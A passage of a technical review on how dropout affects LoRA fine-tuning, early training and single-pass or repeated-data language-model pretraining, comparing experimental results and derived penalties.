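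They also fine-tuned a network on MNIST with LoRA at various dropout rates. The final size of A varied by about 30 per cent between dropout rates, and that of B by more than 500 per cent. This confirms that dropout affects B far more than A, but not that it slows the start of training, because the sizes were measured at the end. Part of the contrast comes from initialisation, since A starts with large random values and B starts at zero. The large change in B suggests that the penalty had already acted by the end of these runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it cannot.

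### Fine-tuning on the averaged loss

The expected LoRA loss has a closed form, so one can train on it directly and compare the result with training on random masks. Huang and Balestriero pretrained a three-layer network on 4,096 MNIST images, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 512 other images, once with random masks and once on the expected loss. The difference in test loss between the two runs grew with the dropout rate. During training, it peaked after a few hundred steps and then slowly declined.

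This is their most direct test of the argument, because it keeps the penalty and removes the noise. They interpret the gap as harm that dropout does in short runs. But almost any such comparison would produce a gap of this shape. Both runs start from the same weights, so the difference begins at zero, and it should shrink again if both approach similar solutions. Any harm would therefore appear smallest in the shortest runs. The closed form is also exact only for the squared loss with no non-linear layer above LoRA, so some of the gap could come from error in the formula. And the experiment compares two forms of dropout, so it doesn't show whether either is better than fine-tuning without dropout.

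### Ten epochs on one dataset

The language-model experiment fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, on Bias in Bios, where the task is to identify people's occupations from descriptions of them. The results are averages over three runs at each dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Accuracy at epoch 3 (%) | Accuracy at epoch 10 (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Epoch of highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
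| 0 | 77.92 | 78.00 | 79.81 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 77.96 | 79.95 | 80.27 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 77.68 | 80.50 | 80.54 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 77.44 | 80.77 | 80.78 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 77.22 | 80.65 | 80.65 | 10 |

High dropout rates gave the worst results early in training but were among the best later. They were at most 0.7 percentage points worse than no dropout at epoch 3, and up to 2.8 points better at epoch 10. Dropout would still have helped with early stopping, because the best result without it was almost a point below the best result with it.

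Huang and Balestriero take the early deficit as confirmation that the noise has not yet averaged out, but a simpler explanation is that there was little overfitting to prevent at epoch 3, since accuracy without dropout kept rising until epoch 6. A ridge penalty, which involves no noise, could also lower accuracy at that stage and raise it later. Distinguishing the two explanations would require further runs with the penalty and no masks, like those on MNIST.

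The experiment shows that run length matters to practitioners, whatever the cause. Fine-tuning runs commonly last three epochs, and in this experiment a dropout rate of 0.2 had not yet begun to help by that point.

### Very little happens at a rate of 0.05

In *ALLoRA*, Huang and Balestriero propose a method of the same name to replace LoRA. It removes dropout and the scaling factor, and gives each row of the weight change a learning rate that falls as the row grows. To check whether dropout matters, they also ran ALLoRA with a dropout rate of 0.05.

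The first comparison covered nine pairs of model and classification dataset, each at three learning rates, with five two-epoch runs per setting. Removing dropout raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points on average, with individual differences ranging from −0.43 to 0.69. ALLoRA without dropout beat ordinary LoRA with dropout by 0.33 points on average, so most of that gain must come from the adaptive learning rate.

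The second comparison used eight commonsense reasoning tests and three epochs of fine-tuning:

| Model | Rank | With dropout (%) | Without dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 16 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 85.8 | 85.7 |

Dropout was ahead in three of the six settings. Huang and Balestriero say the lack of a clear difference in the classification results matches their theory, but it is also consistent with many other theories because the dropout rate, 0.05, is so low. At that rate, the factor κ is only 0.053. In a linear layer with masks on uncorrelated inputs, even an infinitely long run on the expected dropout loss would shrink the fine-tuned change by just 5 per cent. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether short runs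 prevent the penalty from acting. At least at this rate, though, they do count against the paper's title, which calls dropout a "fatal flaw" of LoRA.

### Where the code puts the mask

Huang and Balestriero write that LoRA applies its dropout mask at the bottleneck, but the usual code applies it elsewhere. The version published by Cerebras, an AI hardware maker, is adapted from Microsoft's original LoRA code and applies dropout to the input x before A. MMPretrain, a library for image models, does the same. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* lets users mask either the input or the output after B, with the output as the default.

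The penalty depends on where the dropout mask is applied. Masking the input gives the linear regression penalty, with row k of AB in place of the weight of feature k. Masking the output multiplies each component of xAB by its own random number, so the variance is κ times the squared output.

| Position of the mask | Dropout penalty | Learned change when diag(3, 1) fits best | Learned weights when (1, 0) fits best |
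|---|---|---|---|
| Input | κ Σₖ sₖ‖(AB)ₖ‖² | diag(1.5, 0.5) | (0.405, 0.238) |
| Bottleneck | κ Σⱼ ‖Xvⱼ‖²‖uⱼ‖² | diag(2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Output | κ‖XAB‖² | diag(1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

Here sₖ is the squared norm of input feature k, and (AB)ₖ is row k of AB. Both examples use q = 0.5. The first has rank 2 and two uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1. The second has rank 1, one output, and the two inputs from the earlier regression example, which have correlation 0.8.

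The results for the input and bottleneck masks are those derived earlier for linear models. The output mask does the least, because it neither removes weak directions nor moves weight to a correlated feature. Its expected loss can be rewritten as

‖Z − XAB‖² + κ‖XAB‖² = (1/q)‖qZ − XAB‖² + constant,

so its minimum is simply q times the change that LoRA would learn without dropout. One could get the same result by training without masks and multiplying the scaling factor α by q afterwards. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide*, from a company that makes fine-tuning software, in fact recommends halving α after training as a remedy for overfitting.

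The correction about the first steps holds for all three dropout positions. Each penalty is quadratic in B, so its gradients for A and B are both zero at B = 0. The dropout noise is not zero there. A short calculation with random A shows that, at all three positions, the noise is typically √κ times the size of a single example's gradient for B. Before averaging over the batch, that is 23 per cent at a dropout rate of 0.05 and 100 per cent at 0.5.

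### Masking the bottleneck on purpose

In *DropLoRA*, Zhang (2025) tested the bottleneck mask that Huang and Balestriero had analysed. The method is dropout on a hidden layer, and Zhang's sample code implements it with a standard dropout function. Zhang calls it pruning, however, and argues that it differs from ordinary dropout because it removes LoRA's hidden units instead of inputs.

The training settings give an idea of what a "short" run means. With batches of 128 examples, Zhang's runs lasted about 4,000 steps for commonsense reasoning, 3,100 for mathematics and 2,500 for code. These are average accuracies in per cent:

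| Task | Llama 2 7B, LoRA | Llama 2 7B, with bottleneck mask | Llama 3 8B, LoRA | Llama 3 8B, with bottleneck mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 84.38 | 84.91 | 86.78 | 87.61 |
| Mathematics | 40.84 | 41.55 | 55.45 | 56.03 |
| Code | 30.09 | 32.37 | 64.34 | 65.37 |

The extra masks improved every average in runs of only one to three epochs. The gain was largest at a dropout rate of 0.3. At 0.5, the method still helped on commonsense reasoning but did worse than LoRA on mathematics and code. Its advantage over LoRA also narrowed at low ranks, which Zhang attributes to too few units being left at each step.

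These results contradict the prediction that bottleneck dropout mainly harms short runs, but not decisively. Zhang tried several rates for the mask while leaving LoRA's settings fixed, which favours the new method, and does not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Most gains are below one point, and on one of the two code tests Llama 3 did worse with the mask, at 60.4 against 62.8 per cent. Even if the gains are real, the penalty may not be the cause. The mask also adds noise and randomly skips updates, and earlier experiments found that either can help by itself in some networks. Zhang attributes the gains to each mask training a different low-dimensional part of the model, with an effect similar to averaging an ensemble, but leaves a theoretical explanation open.

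### Small effects on accuracy, clearer effects on memorisation

Other fine-tuning experiments also found modest effects. *PE-Mamba* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated images that uses LoRA, reports accuracies between 95.7 and 96.6 per cent at all dropout rates tested, with the best result at 0.1. No dropout and a rate of 0.3 gave similar results, which the paper attributes to LoRA's low rank already providing enough regularisation.

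*Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) used a much higher rate, 0.5, on a model of brain recordings with only 5.8 million weights. The experimenters reasoned that a small model needs more dropout, since earlier advice for language models was a rate of 0.1 for 7 and 13 billion weights and 0.05 for 33 and 65 billion. Dropout left classification accuracy unchanged or improved it, and the improvement typically grew with the rank, plausibly because a higher rank leaves more room for overfitting.

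*asLLR* (2025) describes a language model that ranks potential car buyers. The model did best after a single epoch, so overfitting set in quickly. Low and high dropout rates both worked better than intermediate ones, and the paper recommends 0.5. Neither the averaged theory nor its critics would predict this U-shaped pattern. It may be chance, since the results come from one company's dataset.

Dropout seems to reduce memorisation in fine-tuning even where it hardly changes accuracy, so accuracy may be a poor measure of its regularising effect. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data, and it succeeds more often when a model has memorised its examples. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA became less effective as the dropout rate rose, with little loss of usefulness at moderate rates. Attackers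 who could compare the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one still did better than those who could not. The experiment does not separate the effect of dropout's penalty from that of its noise.

Dropout can also help when fine-tuning updates all the weights, but the oldest evidence comes from very long runs. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues pretrained a network on MNIST without labels, then fine-tuned it with dropout. It made about 92 test errors, compared with about 118 after ordinary fine-tuning. For another type of pretrained network, dropout reduced test errors from 94 to 79. The first run lasted 1,000 epochs with batches of 100 images, or about 600,000 steps, so it doesn't show what dropout does in a run of 3,000 steps.

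In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) advocate far higher dropout rates than are usual in LoRA. They are motivated by the fact that training and test data often follow different distributions. Their work shows that fine-tuning can work with strong dropout, but it is weaker evidence about dropout's regularisation penalty, since a method can help with distribution shift without reducing ordinary overfitting.

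Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives a default LoRA dropout rate of 0 for its widely used fine-tuning library, and code from Cerebras, NVIDIA and MMPretrain has the same default. In its guide, Unsloth calls LoRA dropout "not that useful" and cites Huang and Balestriero's paper for the view that it may be unreliable in short runs. Unsloth also recommends a rate of about 0.1 to anyone who suspects overfitting, which is consistent with the Bias in Bios results.

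### Adding the penalty directly

If the noise is the problem in short runs, one could keep the penalty and reduce or remove the noise. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) take a partial step in this direction in *R-Drop*. They run each example through the model with two different dropout masks and add the difference between the two output distributions to the loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. They report substantial gains when fine-tuning large pretrained models for text and images. *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* (2024) combines a similar term with LoRA and with masks inside the attention and feed-forward layers.

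For the squared loss, the connection to the dropout penalty is exact if the masked predictions average to the full prediction. Two independent masks m₁ and m₂ then give

E‖f(m₁) − f(m₂)‖² = 2 Var[f(m)] = 2R.

Penalising disagreement therefore strengthens the dropout penalty without a higher dropout rate. But the method still draws random masks, so the noise remains.

Agrawal and colleagues replaced the random masks in small Transformers with deterministic terms, with mixed results beyond CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, their best deterministic version reached 56.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.1 per cent for the best version with random masks. In two further tests, which resemble fine-tuning more closely, they trained a two-layer Transformer to find actions in videos, using features from a frozen pretrained network. On a scale up to 100, the deterministic version scored 64.7 against 64.6 for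 random masks with one set of features, and 56.5 against 55.9 with the other.

Their terms differ from the dropout penalty. For the feed-forward layers, their formula reduces to ½(1 − q)²‖XW‖², where X holds the layer's inputs and W its weights. This has the form of the penalty for masking outputs, although they set out to describe masks on inputs. The discrepancy arises because they use the factor (1 − q)² for every pair of features, but when a feature is paired with itself, the correct factor for their unscaled masks is 1 − q. At their dropout rate of 0.2, they therefore use 0.04 for these pairs instead of 0.2. Rescaling the whole term cannot fix this, because the missing part has a different form.

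For LoRA with masks on the input, the exact penalty for one linear layer and the squared loss is cheap to compute. Writing αₖ for row k of A, it equals

κ Σₖ sₖ αₖBBᵀαₖᵀ,

which needs only the small r × r matrix BBᵀ and never the full product AB. In a language model, it would be an approximation at best. Comparing it with random masks and with no dropout, over runs of different lengths, would test Huang and Balestriero's argument more directly than any of the experiments so far.

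There is some evidence that a deterministic penalty can have an effect within a typical fine-tuning run. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) trained LoRA for 3,000 steps on top of frozen image models, with 50 strengths of an explicit penalty between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. Performance peaked at a moderate strength. For two of the four image models, the best strength was within a factor of 1.8 of the theoretical prediction in every task. However, the penalty was not the one that dropout produces, and the runs trained a linear classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5. Zhang's language models used a learning rate of 0.0003 and an optimiser that rescales every gradient, so a penalty could have much less effect in the same number of steps.

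## What does dropout do early in training and in a single pass over the data?

When a language model sees each training text only once, constant dropout usually makes it worse, even if the run is very long. Dropout helps when a model large enough to memorise its data sees the same data many times. Early in training, dropout's effect depends heavily on the learning rate, and experimental results conflict on whether it steadies the updates.

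### A small network on fresh data

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied dropout over the course of training when each step uses a new example and a new dropout mask. In their teacher-student setting, a fixed network (the teacher) labels random inputs and a second network (the student) learns to imitate it. Each input x has d independent, normally distributed components. The teacher has r₀ hidden units, the student has r, and each label includes random noise with variance σ².

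The hidden units have the S-shaped activation function g(z) = erf(z/√2). With mean-one masks, the student's output is

f(x) = q Σⱼ mⱼ g(wⱼ·x/√d),

and training changes only the incoming weights wⱼ. Mori and Mignacco use unscaled masks, fix every outgoing weight at 1 and multiply the output by q at test time. With mean-one masks, this is the same as fixing the outgoing weights at q. Lowering q therefore shrinks the student's output as well as dropping more units.

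The error on new data depends on the student's weights only through the dot products Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d, between student units i and j, and Pᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ/d, between student unit i and the weights vₙ of teacher unit n. With two student units and one teacher unit, there are five of these, even if the student has 100,000 weights. When d is large, they follow a set of differential equations in the training time τ, the number of steps divided by d.

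In the equations, the terms proportional to the learning rate η describe gradient flow on the expected dropout loss for new data. The terms proportional to η² come from the randomness of individual examples, labels and masks, which expected-loss analyses leave out.

### The early phase

If the student's weights start at zero, its error at first changes at a rate proportional to

η²(r₀/3 + σ²)(q³ + (r − 1)q⁴) − ηr₀q².

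(The published formula swaps q³ and q⁴, but the optimum given with it is correct.) The last term is the progress from aligning with the teacher. The first is the damage from fitting individual noisy examples. Its q³ part comes from each unit's own noise, and its q⁴ part from noise that the units share because they trained on the same examples. For two student units, one teacher unit and η = 1, these are the keep probabilities that lower the error fastest:

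| Label noise σ² | Best q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

Mori and Mignacco attribute this pattern to the units' independence. Under dropout, two units often train on different examples, so they fit different noise, which partly cancels when the student adds their outputs. In a run with q = 0.68 and σ = 0.3, dropout made the noise in the two units less correlated and substantially lowered the test error, even though each unit aligned less well with the teacher.

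However, they also found that if the learning rate is tuned as well, the best q is 1 (no dropout) at any level of label noise. With σ² = 1 in the same example, the best learning rate is about 0.19. At that rate and without dropout, the error falls about twice as fast as it does at η = 1 with the best q.

The same equations allow a comparison that Mori and Mignacco do not make. Removing the masks but leaving the outgoing weights at q changes the q³ in the formula to q⁴ and nothing else, so the error falls faster. In this phase, the masks lower the correlation by giving each unit extra noise of its own, not by reducing the noise that the units share. The benefit comes from the smaller outgoing weights, which shorten the average update and have much the same effect as a lower learning rate.

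### The plateau and what follows

The error soon reaches a plateau, where every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. At a very small learning rate, label noise does not affect this plateau and the best q is close to 1. For two student units and one teacher unit, the best q is 0.931, which lowers the error only from 0.0044 to 0.0042. For very wide students, it approaches 11/12, whatever the size of the teacher.

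A larger learning rate brings the label noise back in. To first order, the best q in the two-unit example is

0.931 + η(0.023 − 6.445σ²),

or about 0.87 for η = 0.01 and σ² = 1. An analysis of the expected dropout loss alone would miss this dependence on the noise, because it keeps only the terms proportional to η.

To leave the plateau, the student's units must specialise, each aligning mainly with one teacher unit. Without dropout, small differences between the units grow until they specialise. For students and teachers of equal size and a small learning rate, Mori and Mignacco prove that the plateau becomes stable below a critical keep probability, so a student with a lower keep probability stays on the plateau however long it trains.

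The best q can therefore depend on the run length. In numerical examples with η = 0.1 and little label noise (σ = 0.1), weak or no dropout was best both before and after specialisation. With σ = 1, a student at q = 0.7 did better in the end than one at q = 0.96, although only the student at q = 0.96 specialised. With σ = 0.7, a lower q was better before specialisation and a higher q was better after it.

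These equations still replace the finite network with a limit in which the number of inputs d and the number of steps go to infinity at a fixed ratio, while the number of hidden units stays finite and the learning rate stays above zero. Run-to-run differences disappear in this limit, so the equations describe a typical run and not only the average over runs. At d = 50,000, a single simulated run closely matched them for 250,000 steps. But the inputs are unstructured random noise, and the theory does not cover repeated examples, which Mori and Mignacco leave to future work.

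### Dropout only at the start

Underfitting means that a network has not even fitted its training data well. For such networks, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, proposed early dropout, which uses masks in the first part of a run and then turns them off. They trained small image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

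| Network | No dropout | Constant dropout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixer-S | 71.0 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Swin-F | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |

The gains from early dropout are small but mostly larger than the variation between runs. They may be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of several early dropout rates. In all three networks, early dropout also lowered the final training loss, whereas a regulariser usually raises it. Early dropout brought no gain in ViT-B, a larger network that overfits. Reversing the schedule, by starting stochastic depth only after 50 epochs, raised ViT-B's accuracy from 81.6 to 82.3 per cent.

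To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues measured gradient directions in ViT-T. At various points in training, they computed gradients on several random batches and averaged the distance

½(1 − cos θ)

over all pairs, where θ is the angle between two gradients. They call this average the gradient direction variance. They also averaged the same distance between each batch gradient and the gradient on the whole dataset with dropout off, and call the result the gradient direction error.

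For about the first 1,000 steps, the network trained with dropout scored lower on both measures than the network without it, but after that its error was higher. Over the first 1,500 steps, dropout or stochastic depth lowered the average error by 7 to 19 per cent across several networks and optimisers. The dropout network also had smaller gradients but moved further from its starting point, which suggests that its steps were more consistent in direction.

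The batch-size results support this explanation. Larger batches already give more accurate gradients, and early dropout stopped helping when Liu and colleagues doubled the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 images. The timing fits it less well. By default, they left dropout on for 50 epochs, or about 15,000 steps, long after the measured advantage had ended, although five epochs also worked.

Liu and colleagues also found that the training loss during the dropout phase was no lower than without dropout, even measured with the masks off. The advantage appeared only after they turned dropout off. They suggest that early dropout leads to a better local optimum rather than faster progress, but call for further study. Masking only the updates was enough early in training in the two-layer MNIST networks described earlier, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it would be enough in their networks.

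### Can masks add noise and still steady the gradient?

The claim that dropout makes gradients more consistent is compatible with the idea that masks add noise, because the two concern different quantities. Mask noise is the variation in the gradient from one mask to another when the examples and weights are held fixed. Liu and colleagues compared only the directions of gradients, across different batches in two separately trained networks.

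At fixed weights, the variance of the gradient has two parts: the variance between batches after averaging over masks, and the variance caused by the random masks for a given batch, averaged over batches. Dropout always adds the second part, but it can reduce the first by changing the mask-averaged gradient or by leading the network to weights where gradients differ less between batches. The total variance can therefore rise or fall.

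The angle between batch gradients can also change while their variance stays the same. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their distance is 0.5. If the dropout penalty adds (1, 0) to both, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the distance falls to 0.2 even though the difference between them is unchanged. This example only illustrates the measure, since it lengthens the gradients, whereas dropout shortened them in the actual experiment.

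Liu and colleagues describe their result as a bias-variance trade-off. The masked gradient is a biased estimate of the full network's gradient, but they argue that its lower variance outweighs the bias early in training. In this report's terms, the bias is the gradient of the dropout penalty.

It is unclear whether the result extends to language models. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, measured gradient direction variance in language models with fewer than 100 million weights. The variance was higher with dropout than without it throughout training, particularly at the start. However, their printed formula does not make clear whether they averaged distances or similarities between gradients. If they averaged similarities, the higher values would mean that gradient directions varied less with dropout.

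Hillier and colleagues also tried early dropout on OpenWebText, a dataset large enough that their models did not overfit. Perplexity was 2.29 without dropout and 2.34 with constant dropout at a rate of 0.1. Lowering the rate gradually from 0.1 to zero over the first 5,000 steps gave 2.26, but turning dropout off abruptly at step 5,000 gave 2.33. They describe the gain as weak. If it is real and their variance measurements are right, steadier gradients cannot explain it.

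### Language models that see each text once

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested constant and early dropout in single-pass training. They trained BERT, which fills in hidden words, on 10 billion tokens of web text at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, on a large mixed collection of text. They trained the 160-million-weight and 1.4-billion-weight models at rates of 0 and 0.3, and the larger one also at 0.15.

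Models trained without dropout had lower language-model loss in every comparison. In the larger Pythia model, the loss rose with the dropout rate. The Pythia models without dropout also did better on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena and tests whether a model gives the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability.

When pretrained without dropout, BERT did better on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and marginally better on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout when fine-tuning all models for both benchmarks, so the differences come from pretraining.

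Early dropout, used for the first 35 per cent of training and then turned off abruptly, also did worse than no dropout. The batches contained only 32 texts for the smaller Pythia model and 4 for the larger one. If early dropout works by making noisy batch gradients more consistent, it should have been especially useful with such small batches, so the poor result counts against that explanation. The abrupt end may have contributed to the result, since it also did badly in the experiments of Hillier and colleagues, but in the image networks it worked about as well as a gradual one.

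Liu, Bauer and Manning also asked whether dropout changes how BERT stores facts. They swapped the objects of known facts and trained two editing methods, MEND and ReFT, to make the model reproduce the false versions. MEND converts a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted weight change. After enough pretraining, it succeeded significantly more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT adjusts the model's internal representations and worked equally well with and without dropout.

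They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change with a local edit. The MEND result fits this idea, but they did not look for the copies directly.

The expected-loss analysis offers a reason why dropout hurts in a single pass. If every example is new, the gradient without dropout is on average the gradient of the loss on new data. Training then has no tendency to overfit, so the penalty has nothing to correct, but it still pulls the weights away from the best solution, as in the earlier regression example with two correlated features. A longer run makes this worse because the penalty has more time to move the weights.

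The mask noise could also be responsible, and Liu, Bauer and Manning did not separate the two possible causes. Joo and colleagues improved their language models by masking only the updates, so the harm may come from masking the forward pass. However, their models and optimisers differed from those of Liu, Bauer and Manning.

### Few steps and few repetitions

A single-pass run repeats no data, but it can still be long. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) varied how many times the data was repeated while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They trained T5, a Transformer that fills in missing text, for 2¹⁹ (524,288) steps on the web-text dataset C4. One set of runs used about 34 billion tokens once, and the other used about 134 million tokens 256 times. The table shows their accuracies (in per cent) at predicting missing tokens, along with ViT-T's ImageNet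 accuracies from the 2023 experiments.

| Run | Steps | Passes over the data | Without dropout | With constant dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 34 billion tokens | 524,288 | 1 | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| T5, 134 million tokens | 524,288 | 256 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | about 88,000 | 300 | 73.9 | 67.9 |

Dropout lowered T5's accuracy by 0.9 points in the single pass and raised it by 1.2 points on the repeated data. Both runs applied the penalty for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from the data. With repetition, dropout recovered less than half of the 2.8 points the model lost by training on so little text.

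A short run can also repeat its data many times. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on only 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes, then rose continuously as the model overfitted. With their large batches, those 16 passes took only 1,152 steps, about one five-hundredth as many as T5 took for its single pass.

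The number of steps and the learning rate determine how far dropout's penalty has moved the weights, while repetition of the data helps determine whether that movement is useful. In the Bias in Bios fine-tuning runs described earlier, steps and repetitions increased together, so those results cannot show which of the two made dropout helpful.

Repetition alone does not determine whether dropout helps either. Dropout lowered ViT-T's accuracy by 6 points even after 300 passes over the data, because the network is small for a dataset of that size and the training code also altered the images at random. Xue and colleagues found that models with more weights overfitted more on repeated text. When they repeated a dataset four times as large just as often, with larger batches, accuracy did not decline.

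Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, combine these factors in one formula. Let E be the number of passes, W the number of weights and U the number of different tokens. They compared each run on repeated text with a run of the same length on fresh text. In models with 23 to 361 million weights, not counting the word embeddings, the extra loss from repetition was about

0.02 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (E − 1)W/U.

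A single pass has z = 0 whatever its length. In Chai and Xiong's experiments on a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one, so a run with two passes probably has little overfitting for dropout to prevent. But Chai and Xiong did not vary dropout, and the "BPE-dropout" they used splits words into tokens at random and leaves all units on.

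### Is dropout still the best remedy for repeated data?

In 2023, Xue and colleagues concluded that dropout was the only common regulariser that clearly reduced the damage from repeating training data. Label smoothing and stochastic depth brought no real improvement, and weight decay made training fail. Hillier and colleagues later also saw a large benefit from dropout on Simple English Wikipedia, a small dataset that their models overfitted. A dropout rate of 0.1 reduced perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88.

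Xue and colleagues trained one model without dropout for the first 33,000 of its 524,288 steps and with dropout after that. It learned faster at the start than a model trained with dropout throughout, and it ended with about the same accuracy. On repeated data, dropout is thus least needed early in training, as one would expect if the model overfits only later.

Larger models needed more dropout. In a T5 model with 2.8 billion weights, accuracy still declined slightly late in training at a rate of 0.1, and rates of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. This trend agrees with the theory that width weakens the penalty at a fixed q, but the tendency of larger models to overfit more could also explain it. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

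More recent work uses weight decay as the main remedy. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and a well-chosen number of passes, its loss on new text was 3.88. Tuning the weight decay and learning rate as well lowered the loss to 3.42, and the best weight decay was much larger than usual. Weight decay therefore probably failed in 2023 because of the settings used, since Xue and colleagues report only one unstable run with it.

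Much of the other recent work adds noise to the input text instead of masking hidden units. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, computed on a copy of each text with randomly masked tokens. With strong weight decay already in use, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain was smaller in smaller models, about 0.006 with 72 million weights. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) also proposes dropping tokens when a model trains repeatedly on limited data from one domain.

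Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of input noise. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841 and delayed overfitting from the 16th pass to the 28th. Replacing the same share with a special mask token lowered the best loss only to 3.910. Their weight decay was only 0.033, so part of the gain might disappear with the stronger weight decay that Xu and colleagues recommend.

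There is less evidence on dropout itself. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gao and colleagues on a model with 0.6 billion weights. Stronger regularisation, with a weight decay of 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, made ordinary language models competitive with diffusion language models, which resist overfitting better. Xu and colleagues report the result only for the two methods combined, so we can't tell from their account how much of the improvement came from dropout.

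Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes. Chen and colleagues left the combination of input noise and dropout to future work. It therefore remains open whether dropout adds anything to well-tuned weight decay on repeated text.
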